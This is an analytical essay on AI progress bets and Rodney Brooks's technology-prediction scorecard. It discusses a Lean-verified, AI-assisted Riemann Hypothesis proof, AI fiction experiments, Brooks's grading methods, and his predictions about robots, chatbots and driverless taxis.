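The strongest evidence on proofs arrived on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

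Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2, apart from some "trivial" zeros that mathematicians already understand. If this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

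Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pointed out that there was no paper to review. Alpöge had posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can check every step. A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of existing mathematics, certified the proof. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, this involved four checks:

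1. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right. Mathlib already contained one, which experts had vetted.
2. The code had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code had to prove that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they matched.
4. Every step had to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the whole proof.

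Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own checks and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

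This is excellent evidence that the proof is correct. It is less clear whether it meets the bet's proof task, because the bettors want AI to convert proofs from the existing mathematical literature. Alpöge and Claude formalized their own argument, so if a step was awkward to write in Lean, they could look for another route. A system that converts somebody else's paper has to deal with the author's choices, including any step the author calls obvious and doesn't explain.

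The first of the four checks would be harder too. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but it probably won't have one for the main theorem of each of 20 recent papers, so the system would have to write the missing ones itself. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Mathematicians would have to compare the two, and if they missed an error, a proof that Lean accepted could be of a different theorem from the one in the paper.

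Brundage could still make a good case. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to prove any published result that the argument uses and Mathlib lacks. That is much of what the task requires, and the code does it on a far larger scale than the papers the bettors have in mind would need. Those papers have to be fairly close to what existing libraries cover. The technology is also improving quickly. By 26 November, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

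Whether AI has met this task is arguable, but it is probably the closest of the ten to being met. The original word "arbitrary" would have made it nearly impossible, but success on 20 out of 20 suitable papers now looks plausible. If a published paper contains a real mistake, though, even a perfect system couldn't convert its proof. The judges have final discretion over the proof test, so they could replace such a paper or credit the AI for finding the mistake.

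The Riemann proof doesn't help Brundage with the programming task, even though it is also, in a narrow sense, a very long piece of error-free code. Nobody runs a proof to get something done, and Alpöge is far from a non-expert user.

### Books and screenplays

Evidence on AI's literary ability mostly concerns short texts. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared passages of up to 450 words by ChatGPT with passages by 28 writers, most of whom had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing. Both imitated well-known authors. Readers saw the passages in pairs and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on the books of 30 of the authors, separately for each one, and repeated the comparison. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives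 the estimated probability that a reader preferred the AI passage:

| Readers and criterion | Before training on the author's books | After |
|---|---|---|
| Literary evaluators, quality | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Literary evaluators, style | 32% | 74.1% |
| General readers, quality | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers, style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The change among literary evaluators matters most, because they had strongly preferred the human writing at first. Dhillon explained that they had disliked the AI's worn-out metaphors and its habit of spelling out emotions. So training on good books seems to have fixed some of the faults that expert readers notice.

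This is still far from a Pulitzer-caliber book. The 28 writers wrote the human passages, and Ishiguro and Murakami did not take part. One writer noted that she had worked under time pressure and treated the exercise as a paid job. Another was surprised by the AI's humor and irony but pointed out that she had judged excerpts, not a novel. A novelist has to keep a reader interested for hundreds of pages, and 450 words can't show whether AI can do that. Writing like an author is also different from writing well. For the Ishiguro imitations, readers preferred the AI 94% of the time on style and 49% of the time on quality, though there were only 72 comparisons per author.

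AI-generated stories may already have won literary prizes without the judges knowing. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing, which doesn't allow AI writing, went to a story that the detection tool Pangram classified as AI-generated. The writer's agency maintains that the work is his own. The organizers were still investigating when The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* appeared. Pangram had classified an earlier story by the same writer, and all 25 previous winning stories, as human-written. It also scored the winning story of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI. A detector's score doesn't prove who wrote a story, and neither case shows how much a person may have contributed.

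If the suspicions are right, they show that "Pulitzer-caliber" is ambiguous. It could mean good enough to win a prize or good enough to deserve one. The blogger thought the Caine story read as obviously artificial, and wondered whether AI might become a prize-winning author before it becomes a great writer. For a judge who uses the second meaning, winning a prize would prove little. The bet concerns only the quality of the work, so rules like the Caine Prize's don't exclude AI from it, but they do prevent AI from openly winning the prizes that would be the simplest evidence of that quality.

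Even on a generous reading, this evidence falls well short of showing that AI can do the book task, because the AI wrote short stories and Brundage needs whole books. He may also need a non-fiction book, and nobody seems to have produced an AI candidate for that.

There is less evidence about screenplays. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence looked for AI that could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with two characters and a reasonably coherent plot. The best examples it found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. This is better evidence about video generation than about scriptwriting, since a system could write an excellent screenplay without being able to film it.

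The author's test of narrative games is more relevant because these games depend heavily on writing. AI could probably make a simple visual novel, a game in which the player reads a story and makes choices, as good as the "trashiest" ones on sale. It clearly couldn't yet make ten hours of text adventure as good as Counterfeit Monkey, a game the author admires. An Oscar-caliber screenplay is much shorter than such a game, but every scene has to work. AI has not been shown to do the screenplay task either, and the meaning of "caliber" matters less here than for books because there is no strong candidate to argue about.

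### Scientific discoveries

The remaining task is making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries almost unaided. In mathematics, AI has done better on this task than on films, which few people would have expected.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of results from an unreleased model, which was also behind its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that the collection included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and that the model had used an average of three hours of computing per question. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs in Lean, which makes errors in those results much less likely.

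Each question took three hours of computing, which left little opportunity for people to help with the mathematics. But people had posed the questions, and a judge might feel that solving a known problem isn't quite the same as *coming up with* a discovery. It is also debatable whether any single result in the collection is important enough to compare with Nobel-winning work.

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The difficulty here is human involvement. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the finish, and he admitted that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics around the argument. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with the idea of how long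 to make a chain of theta lifts, a technical construction in the proof. Claude seems to have been a genuine collaborator and perhaps the stronger one, but it is hard to describe a collaboration with an expert number theorist as "little or no human involvement".

So the October results fit the limit on human involvement better than the Riemann proof does, though the proof better fits the standard of importance. A panel that considers both might well conclude that AI could make an important enough discovery on its own by the end of 2027, especially since the bettors want to know what is feasible.

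Marcus would have other objections. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a judge could take "scientific" to exclude mathematics. The proof also might not count as "paradigm-shifting", because confirming a famous hypothesis changes how mathematicians think only if the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted an explanation to help his colleagues follow the methods, but it will take time to learn how useful the methods are.

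In a September 2026 letter, a group of current and former Caltech mathematicians accused AI companies of spreading "scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" to advertise their products (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*). The letter appeared before the October release and the Riemann proof, but a judge who sympathizes with it may want new understanding as well as correct answers.

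The Clay Institute is unlikely to help the panel. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, it still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. It therefore could not decide before late 2028, and the panel will probably have finished by then.

Opinion inside Anthropic was already fairly favorable to Brundage before the proof. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* in October that 58% of the company's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the share should have been over 95%. Employees know their own product well, though they may be too optimistic about it. Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose concerns led the bettors to soften the proof task, has also become less skeptical. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math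 skills* reports that he conceded a separate bet in August about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading journal.

Whether AI has completed the discovery task is arguable. Read strictly, "little or no human involvement" would rule out the Riemann proof, and "Nobel-caliber" could rule out every other candidate.

### What Brundage still needs

If the judges decided every arguable task in Brundage's favor, he would have six and need two more from films, code, books and screenplays. Films and code look like his best chances, since neither requires AI to match the best human artists. But the judges would have to interpret "bug-free" loosely, and someone would have to produce good evidence on films.

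AI may well improve enough in a year to make this possible. Planned Obsolescence found in August that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than a set of January forecasts had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. But it also noted that tasks tend to be easier for AI when they are easy to specify. Several of the tasks that Brundage still needs are hard to specify, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to them.

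The table gives one informal reading of the evidence up to early December 2026. It is not a ruling by the bet's judges, who may interpret the wording of the tasks differently.

| Task | Label | Best evidence | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Not shown | No full test with a new film | Whether anyone runs a proper test |
| Novels | Arguable | Models can take in whole novels | "Reliably" |
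| Obituaries | Arguable | Better fact-checking, but weak prose | New York Times "quality" |
| Video games | Arguable | ARC-AGI-3 and two Pokémon games | "Almost any" and "new" |
| Legal briefs | Arguable | Software can check that cited cases exist | "Cogent, persuasive", and how many briefs the judges read |
| Code | Not shown | Port of Bun to Rust, from existing code | "Reliably" and "bug-free" |
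| Books | Not shown | Preferred passages of up to 450 words | "Caliber", and the length of a book |
| Screenplays | Not shown | No strong candidate | "Caliber" |
| Discoveries | Arguable | Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results | "Caliber" and "little or no human involvement" |
| Proofs | Arguable | Riemann proof in Lean | "Arbitrary", now 20 out of 20 papers |

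## How Rodney Brooks's scorecard works

Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions, unlike Marcus and Brundage, who need judges to settle their bet. He has published his grades every January since 2019, under rules that are fairly clear and that he has mostly kept. The main weakness is his choice of labels, under which about four in five of his dates can fail only if a technology arrives early. Someone who simply expected slow progress would therefore do well on most of them. In July 2026 he changed the scorecard, making it easier to read but, on the whole, harder to check.

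### The tables and the labels

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published three tables with 18 predictions about self-driving cars (including electric and flying ones), 14 about robotics, AI and machine learning, and 11 about human spaceflight. Some predictions have more than one date. The prediction about a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, for example, has separate dates for a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. The tables contain 53 dates in all, and 52 of them have one of three labels.

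| Label | Meaning | Number of dates | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") | The event will not happen before that year | 36 | It happens before that year |
| BY | The event will happen by that year | 10 | It has not happened by the end of that year |
| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | The event will not happen before 2050 | 6 | It happens before 2050 |

The remaining date is for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into recognizable patterns. Brooks wrote only "2025" for deployed systems, without "NET" or "BY". The missing label matters because if companies had deployed such agents in 2024, "NET 2025" would have been wrong and "BY 2025" would have been right.

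Five of the predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together set a window. For example, Brooks expected the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning to emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027.

Even Brooks sometimes lost track of what his labels committed him to. A reader argued that robots would match a dog's intelligence before they had dexterous hands. He replied that he had used NET dates for both and so, in a sense, hadn't specified an order. But he had also predicted dexterous hands BY 2040 and the dog-like robot NET 2048, which puts the hands first. (He wrote "I hope!" next to 2040, so he may not have considered it a firm prediction.)

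Brooks promised to review the predictions every January until 2050, when he will be 95 and, he suspected, too exhausted to keep arguing about whether he had been right.

To choose the dates, Brooks asked how far each technology had already come. He assumed it was a very long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes existed. If people already used versions of it at scale, he thought it might arrive fairly soon if customers wanted it. He thought even this method could be too optimistic. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996, and his method would have suggested universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic.

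The scorecard mainly tests how quickly technologies spread. For driverless cars, Brooks specified viable businesses, not demonstrations. The scorecard leaves out much of what AI enthusiasts regard as progress. After a program from the AI company DeepMind beat a professional at the video game StarCraft, a reader asked why the list had no game-playing milestones, and Brooks answered that game playing meant "diddly-squat" for the advancement of AI. He may be right about games, but the tables also have no entries for writing software or proving theorems, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about those abilities.

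Brooks's definitions vary a lot in precision. He says a flying car must be able to drive anywhere an ordinary car can. Someone in office clothes, with a few hours of training and no pilot's license, must be able to take it on a 100-mile trip without filing a plan. When a reader asked how to define a dexterous robot hand, Brooks joked that he would know one when he shook hands with it. He also predicted that venture capitalists would realize that a start-up needs more than deep learning, but conceded that nobody could tell exactly when they had.

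### Grades and unchanged text

In his first review, in January 2019, Brooks assigned a color to each grade: green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. "BY 2018" turns green if the event happens in 2018, and blue if it hasn't happened by the end of that year. "NET 2021" turns green if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2020, and red if it has.

He also used a paler blue for NET dates that proved correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later. This is useful because a NET date can be correct even if the forecaster badly misjudged the technology. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) gives the history of one such case, a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021). In January 2021 he called the prediction "technically correct" but admitted that he had expected such lanes to be the way forward, and that nobody seemed to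 be working on them. A year later he changed the grade to too optimistic. He hasn't said how long an event must be overdue before he changes a grade, so the number of green dates depends partly on his discretion. The "hemming and hawing" category, which he added in January 2025, gives him more discretion.

Brooks promised not to edit the original post, even to fix typos. In each review, he copied the tables and put any news in a separate column. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) said he hadn't changed any text in the first three columns since 2018.

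This is almost true. Brooks fixed one typo in the 2019 copy and said so at the time, but a date has also changed. The original post and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) both give NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city. By January 2023 the copy had NET 2021, as does the July 2026 table.

The change looks like a copying mistake, because Brooks didn't declare the prediction correct until January 2022, the earliest he could have under the original date. The change made no difference to the grade, since in his judgment no real service had started by then. Still, a service that opened in 2021 would have refuted the original prediction but not the altered copy. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because he left the 2018 post unchanged.

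### What a correct NET date shows

A reader from Metaculus asked whether Brooks gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its date. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before their NET ("no earlier than") dates, which would make him relatively easy to score. He told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BY dates.

Brooks had reason to prefer NET ("no earlier than") predictions, because they often come true even when the forecaster has no special insight. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. A prediction made on 1 January 2018 that it will happen no earlier than 2028 comes true if the event doesn't happen for ten years, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the annual chance is 2%, this rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

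The table compares that prediction with the window that Brooks gave for the next big thing in AI. (A constant annual chance is a simplification, since most technologies become more likely to arrive as they mature.)

| Chance of the event each year | "NET 2028" comes true | "NET 2023, BY 2027" comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 18% |
| 10% | 35% | 24% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% |

If the event had the same chance of happening each year, the window would have at most a 25% chance of being correct. A correct window is therefore much better evidence that the forecaster knew something about timing. But the prediction about the next big thing in AI is also one of the hardest on the list to judge, because it depends on what people "generally" agree about.

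A correct NET date is stronger evidence for the forecaster's view when other people thought the event was likely to happen sooner. If a skeptic gave an event a 2% chance each year and an enthusiast gave it 20%, ten years without it are nearly eight times as likely on the skeptic's view as on the enthusiast's. If the enthusiast gave it only 5%, those ten years are about 1.4 times as likely on the skeptic's view, which is weak evidence for the skeptic.

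The writer gwern made a blunter version of this criticism, suggesting that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could replace Brooks's roundups. That blanket prediction would do well on the 42 NET and NIML dates, failing only when something arrived early. It would do worse than Brooks on the BY dates if the events he predicted happened, but there are only ten of those, and four concern spaceflight. Three more predict that academics, the technical press and the popular press will start to talk about the limits or the end of deep learning, not that a technology will work. One of those three is dated BY 2017, which had already passed when he published it.

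Many of the predictions also overlap. Brooks gave separate "no earlier than" (NET) dates for a driverless taxi service in one major city, in ten, and in 50. If the first service takes long enough to appear, all three predictions come true for the same reason, and counting them as three independent successes overstates his accuracy.

Brooks's best reply is that many people in 2018 expected these things much sooner, and he has some good evidence. His original tables noted that the rocket company SpaceX planned to land cargo on Mars by 2022, while he said no earlier than 2026. The most recent forecast for sending two paying customers around the Moon was the end of 2018, and he said no earlier than 2020. For driverless cars, he kept a slide of forecasts that others had made by March 2017. Brooks reported that none of them had come true by January 2023, although some were not yet due.

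Company timetables are a fairly weak benchmark, though. An executive who announces a date may be trying to attract investors or motivate engineers, and may privately expect a delay. Some of Brooks's readers already thought his dates were reasonable or optimistic. One considered it completely unrealistic to have people on Mars by 2032 and suggested 2050 at the earliest. The Metaculus reader had offered to turn some of the predictions into questions on the site, and a pooled forecast from 2018 would have been a much better benchmark.

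Brooks's prediction about electric cars shows that a "no earlier than" (NET) date can still be risky. He predicted that they wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and many people on social media told him that he was far too pessimistic. In the third quarter of 2022 their share was 6%, and their sales had grown by 68% in a year. He calculated that at that rate they would reach 28% in 2025, and he accepted that he might be wrong. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The prediction looks good because many people disagreed with it and, for a while, sales growth seemed to support them.

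By 2020, Brooks thought that some of his predictions had gone from "really, that long in the future?" to "of course". He may have seen the delays coming before most people did, but easy predictions also look obvious in hindsight. In 2018 he wrote down some of the rival forecasts, which help to tell these two explanations apart.

### The "house cleaning" of July 2026

Brooks overhauled the scorecard on 26 July 2026 instead of on 1 January. He had announced the change in January, explaining that his predictions were about to become much sparser.

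The first change was to grade seven dates early. They were:

- **Due at the end of 2026:** 30% of US car sales being electric (NET 2027), a major city banning parking and human drivers from a sizable area (NET 2027), regular orbital flights for paying customers (NET 2027), and suborbital tourist flights more often than once a week (BY 2026).
- **Due at the end of 2027:** driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks, and robots that carry packages from a vehicle into a house (all NET 2028).

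In January 2019 Brooks had already graded his prediction about the trip around the Moon a year early, because SpaceX had changed its plans. He also graded a failed prediction early, admitting that he had been too optimistic about suborbital flights. One of the two companies in that business had last flown in June 2024 and planned only test flights for late 2026, and the other had announced a two-year pause.

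The predictions about 2026 look safe. Electric cars, for example, would have to more than triple their share of sales within the year for that prediction to fail. The three predictions about 2027 are a little riskier. If each event had an independent 5% annual chance, the chance of at least one happening in the remaining 18 months would be about one in five. The real risk is probably smaller, because companies can rarely deploy something at scale within 18 months if nobody has demonstrated it convincingly, and Brooks says nobody has convincingly demonstrated either kind of robot.

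Brooks put asterisks on the seven predictions he graded before their dates, and he promised to mention each of his specific predictions when its date comes up. If he rechecks those grades then, the early grading will do little harm.

A NET ("no earlier than") date can turn out to be correct because the forecaster expected progress too soon. Brooks wrote of the parking ban that he had been "overly optimistic" and that his NET 2027 date was therefore safe. With only that date, his mistake would have counted as a success, but he also gave the prediction a BY 2031 date, which he now thinks is in grave danger.

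The early grades leave 19 dates open, five of them NIML. The other 14 are all in 2030 or later, so the next three January reviews will have no new dates to grade unless a predicted event happens early. Only two of the 19 are BY dates (the parking ban in 2031 and dexterous robot hands in 2040), so the open predictions are even more one-sided than the original scorecard.

In the July post, Brooks also replaced his long tables with shorter ones that list only the predictions and their dates, with grades shown by color. The new tables are much easier to read, especially on a phone, but they omit his yearly notes explaining the grades and his comments from 2018, including the rival forecasts that show which predictions were bold. All of this remains in the older posts, but a reader who wants to check a grade now has to consult several pages.

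### Five predictions without dated events

Brooks's last change was to give more prominence to five predictions about the decade from 2026 to 2035. He had first posted them on social media in March 2025 and repeated them three weeks later in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He explains that they are about whether certain things will happen in that decade, not when. He doesn't say what would refute them, so the last column of the table contains a suggested refutation for each.

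| Subject | What Brooks expects | What might count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Successful machines will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general computations | A digital quantum computer breaks the encryption widely used online |
| Self-driving cars | Only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether they succeed in the US | Both fail, and another company builds a large, profitable service |
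| Humanoid robots | Their dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking ones will be too unsafe near people without new mechanical systems | Robots with nearly human dexterity become common in ordinary workplaces |
| Neural computation | Several alternatives to today's artificial neurons will emerge, but no clear winner | One alternative clearly wins |
| Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots | Models that can explain which data led to an output will be key to good deployments, and companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep models in check | Hard to say |

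Unlike most punditry, these predictions have a deadline, and a few are also reasonably clear. According to Brooks, the largest number a digital quantum computer had factored by late 2024 was 35 bits long, while the encryption it would have to break uses at least 1,024 bits. If a digital quantum computer could break that encryption by 2036, it would be hard to maintain that only non-digital ones had succeeded.

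The prediction about LLMs is much harder to check. Suppose that in 2035 companies use LLMs everywhere and almost none can trace an answer to its source. Brooks could call these deployments "annoying/dangerous/stupid" and grade his prediction as correct, while someone who found them useful would grade it as wrong. The 2018 tables had a few items this vague, but most named an event and a year.

The vagueness of "pathetic" is a smaller problem, because Brooks could still name some tasks, such as threading a needle or buttoning a shirt, and say how well a robot would have to do them. It would be best to do so soon, because his company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories, and in 2036 he may be judging robot hands made by his competitors.

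## How Brooks's predictions on robots, AI and driverless taxis fared

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up, and useful robots now look further away than he expected. His record on driverless taxis is more mixed. In 2018 he said a taxi service with no driver and no fixed stops would not exist before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo, a driverless-car company that grew out of Google, was running something very like it in San Francisco. Brooks hasn't counted this as a miss, though he probably should. He has also graded himself generously on one prediction about AI software and rather harshly on another.

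The table compares his verdicts with what an outside judge might make of the 2018 wording.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Outside reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Very likely correct |
| Robot that carries a package into a house, deployed | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Very likely correct |
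| Robot that gets around almost any US home, lab demonstration | NET 2026 | No demonstration yet | Probably correct |
| Chatbot with long-term context, deployed | 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably correct |
| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct | Arguable |
| Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Very likely correct |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in one city | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Probably a miss |

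### Robots that help, deliver and climb stairs

The safest of these predictions concerns robots that help elderly people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no one had yet demonstrated a robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks.

The obstacles are largely physical. The robot has to bear part of a person's weight and sense how hard it is pushing. Light humanoid robots do less damage if they fall, but Brooks points out that they are too weak to hold anyone up. Industrial robots have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, but if someone presses it while a robot is balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on the person it was helping.

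Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids, so he has a financial interest in doubting them. But some people with the opposite interest agree with him. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which the founders of several humanoid start-ups played down expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's unsuccessful handheld computer.

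Brooks also predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house before 2025. He mentions a possible counterexample himself, a 2019 film by a carmaker and a robotics company in which a humanoid robot gets out of a van and carries a package up three steps to the front of a house. He calls it "humanoid robot theater" because it showed what such a delivery might look like in an easy setting. The film also doesn't meet the exact terms of his prediction, which require the robot to put the package inside the front door.

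The prediction about homes is less clear-cut. Brooks said that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. In January 2026 he reported that no home robot had coped with a cluttered house and even a single step. But he excluded small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful. His 2018 prediction was only about navigating a home with steps, clutter and narrow gaps, so he has added conditions in his own favor.

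He probably didn't need it. Four-legged robots move around a house better than humanoids, but he says they still slip, take up more width than a person and can't open unfamiliar doors. A robot that can't open doors can't get around "just about any" home.

New demonstrations in 2026 could do little to change these grades. A robot that first crossed a cluttered home in 2026 would be consistent with "no earlier than 2026", and the deployment predictions can fail only if companies deploy such robots by the end of 2027. A good demonstration would count more against Brooks's broader claim that there has been almost no progress, which he bases mainly on his own survey of the field.

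If anything, his dates were too early. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, Brooks (2025) gave a rule that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time. Yet in 2018 he left only three years between the first demonstration of a delivery robot and its deployment, and four years between the first demonstration of a home robot and an expensive product. His later rule would have put the deployment in 2035 at the earliest, not 2028, and the home product in 2036 at the earliest, not 2030.

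### A chatbot that remembers

Brooks admitted error most plainly about chatbots, though that admission may have been mistaken. For 2025 he predicted a deployed conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He thought it would spread quickly once it worked in a laboratory, because many homes already had smart speakers.

In January 2024 Brooks judged that half of this prediction had come true. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and in his view it didn't fall into recognizable patterns, but it had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he graded the prediction as too optimistic and suggested that it might have come true if LLMs had never been developed.

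By then, memory was the stronger half of the case. OpenAI began adding a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024, and a year later extended it to draw on a user's past conversations. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March can ask for a recipe in June and reasonably expect one without nuts. This may be a crude form of long-term context, but the 2018 entry didn't require a sophisticated one.

Brooks explains the failing grade by saying he wants the agent to have something like a memory of particular events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself, so that it talks as if it understands how people's lives and feelings unfold. That would make it a better companion, but it is much more than he predicted.

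The half he accepted in 2024 now looks weaker. In the experiment with imitations of well-known authors, expert readers disliked ChatGPT's worn-out metaphors, and many regular users can recognize a chatbot's favorite phrases. A judge could therefore decide that the prediction holds up on memory but not on patterns, the reverse of Brooks's reasoning. Whether or not his grade is right, he could have argued for a better one and didn't, which is some evidence that he grades in good faith.

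### The "next big thing"

Brooks was more generous when he graded his prediction about the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". He now says the next big thing was LLMs, which arrived in 2023, the first year of the period he predicted. But LLMs are themselves a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them as built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers.

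Brooks's best defense is a reply he wrote within days of making the prediction. A commenter named Yann had argued that deep learning would not go away because it was a general idea, like the heat engine, and not one particular machine, like the steam engine. Brooks agreed and said he had meant the hype. He said that in a few years AI would have a new "poster child" that applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning.

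LLMs fit that description well. Because Brooks gave it in January 2018, he can't have invented it later to rescue the prediction. He also named something people could count, although nobody seems to have counted it. But a reader who saw only the table would naturally take "beyond deep learning" to mean a different technology, and Brooks never added the description to the entry.

The date is also a close call. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a month before the predicted period began. Brooks says it was in the public mind that December but became the big thing only during 2023, and he admits he was lucky. The underlying technology was older. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) had dismissed GPT-3, an earlier LLM from OpenAI, as an overhyped stupidity. The prediction holds because it was about general agreement, which came later than the technology.

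Even if the prediction counts as correct, it shows little insight into where AI was going. Brooks concedes that he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He also takes credit for saying that researchers would already have published papers on it, and the key paper on LLMs did appear in June 2017. But most technologies that become famous within ten years already have some published papers at the start, so this was a fairly safe guess.

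### Taxis with a human on call

Three of Brooks's taxi predictions look safe on almost any definition of "driverless". He predicted that the first service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours, would come no earlier than 2022. Waymo opened a service to the public in October 2020 with nobody in the driver's seat, but Brooks refused to count it because remote staff monitored the cars. A simpler reason to exclude it was that it ran in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, rather than in a major city.

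His dates for wider services were also sound. He said that driverless taxis would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo was in three at the end of 2024. It was in five a year later and planned to reach ten during 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to refute his prediction about 50 cities. But in May 2026 it stopped its cars from using freeways after several safety incidents.

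Only the fourth prediction is disputed. Brooks said that a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032, even if it covered only part of the city. He added in the table that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Waymo told its customers that it gave four million rides in 2024.

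Brooks put the prediction under "hemming and hawing", his category for achievements that only look like what he predicted, instead of grading it as too pessimistic. When he introduced the category, he said it applied mostly to technologies that secretly relied on "humans in the loop that the companies never disclose". Yet in the same post he said that the taxi companies do acknowledge their remote staff, though not very loudly. In July 2026 he defined the category without mentioning secrecy, saying only that companies didn't deliver what they had promised.

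Comparing Waymo's service with what car executives were promising in 2018 is an odd way to grade Brooks's own predictions, because it tests the executives' promises rather than what he wrote.

#### What the humans do

Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Gig workers, whom Waymo finds through the Honk app, earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Remote staff send guidance, such as to turn left instead of right, when a car can't resolve a situation on its own. All three groups cost money, but only the remote staff matter much in judging whether the cars are driverless.

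On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked many intersections. In an explanation Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote staff first. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but too many requests had arrived at once and the replies had been slow. Waymo said it was updating the cars to proceed more decisively in a power cut.

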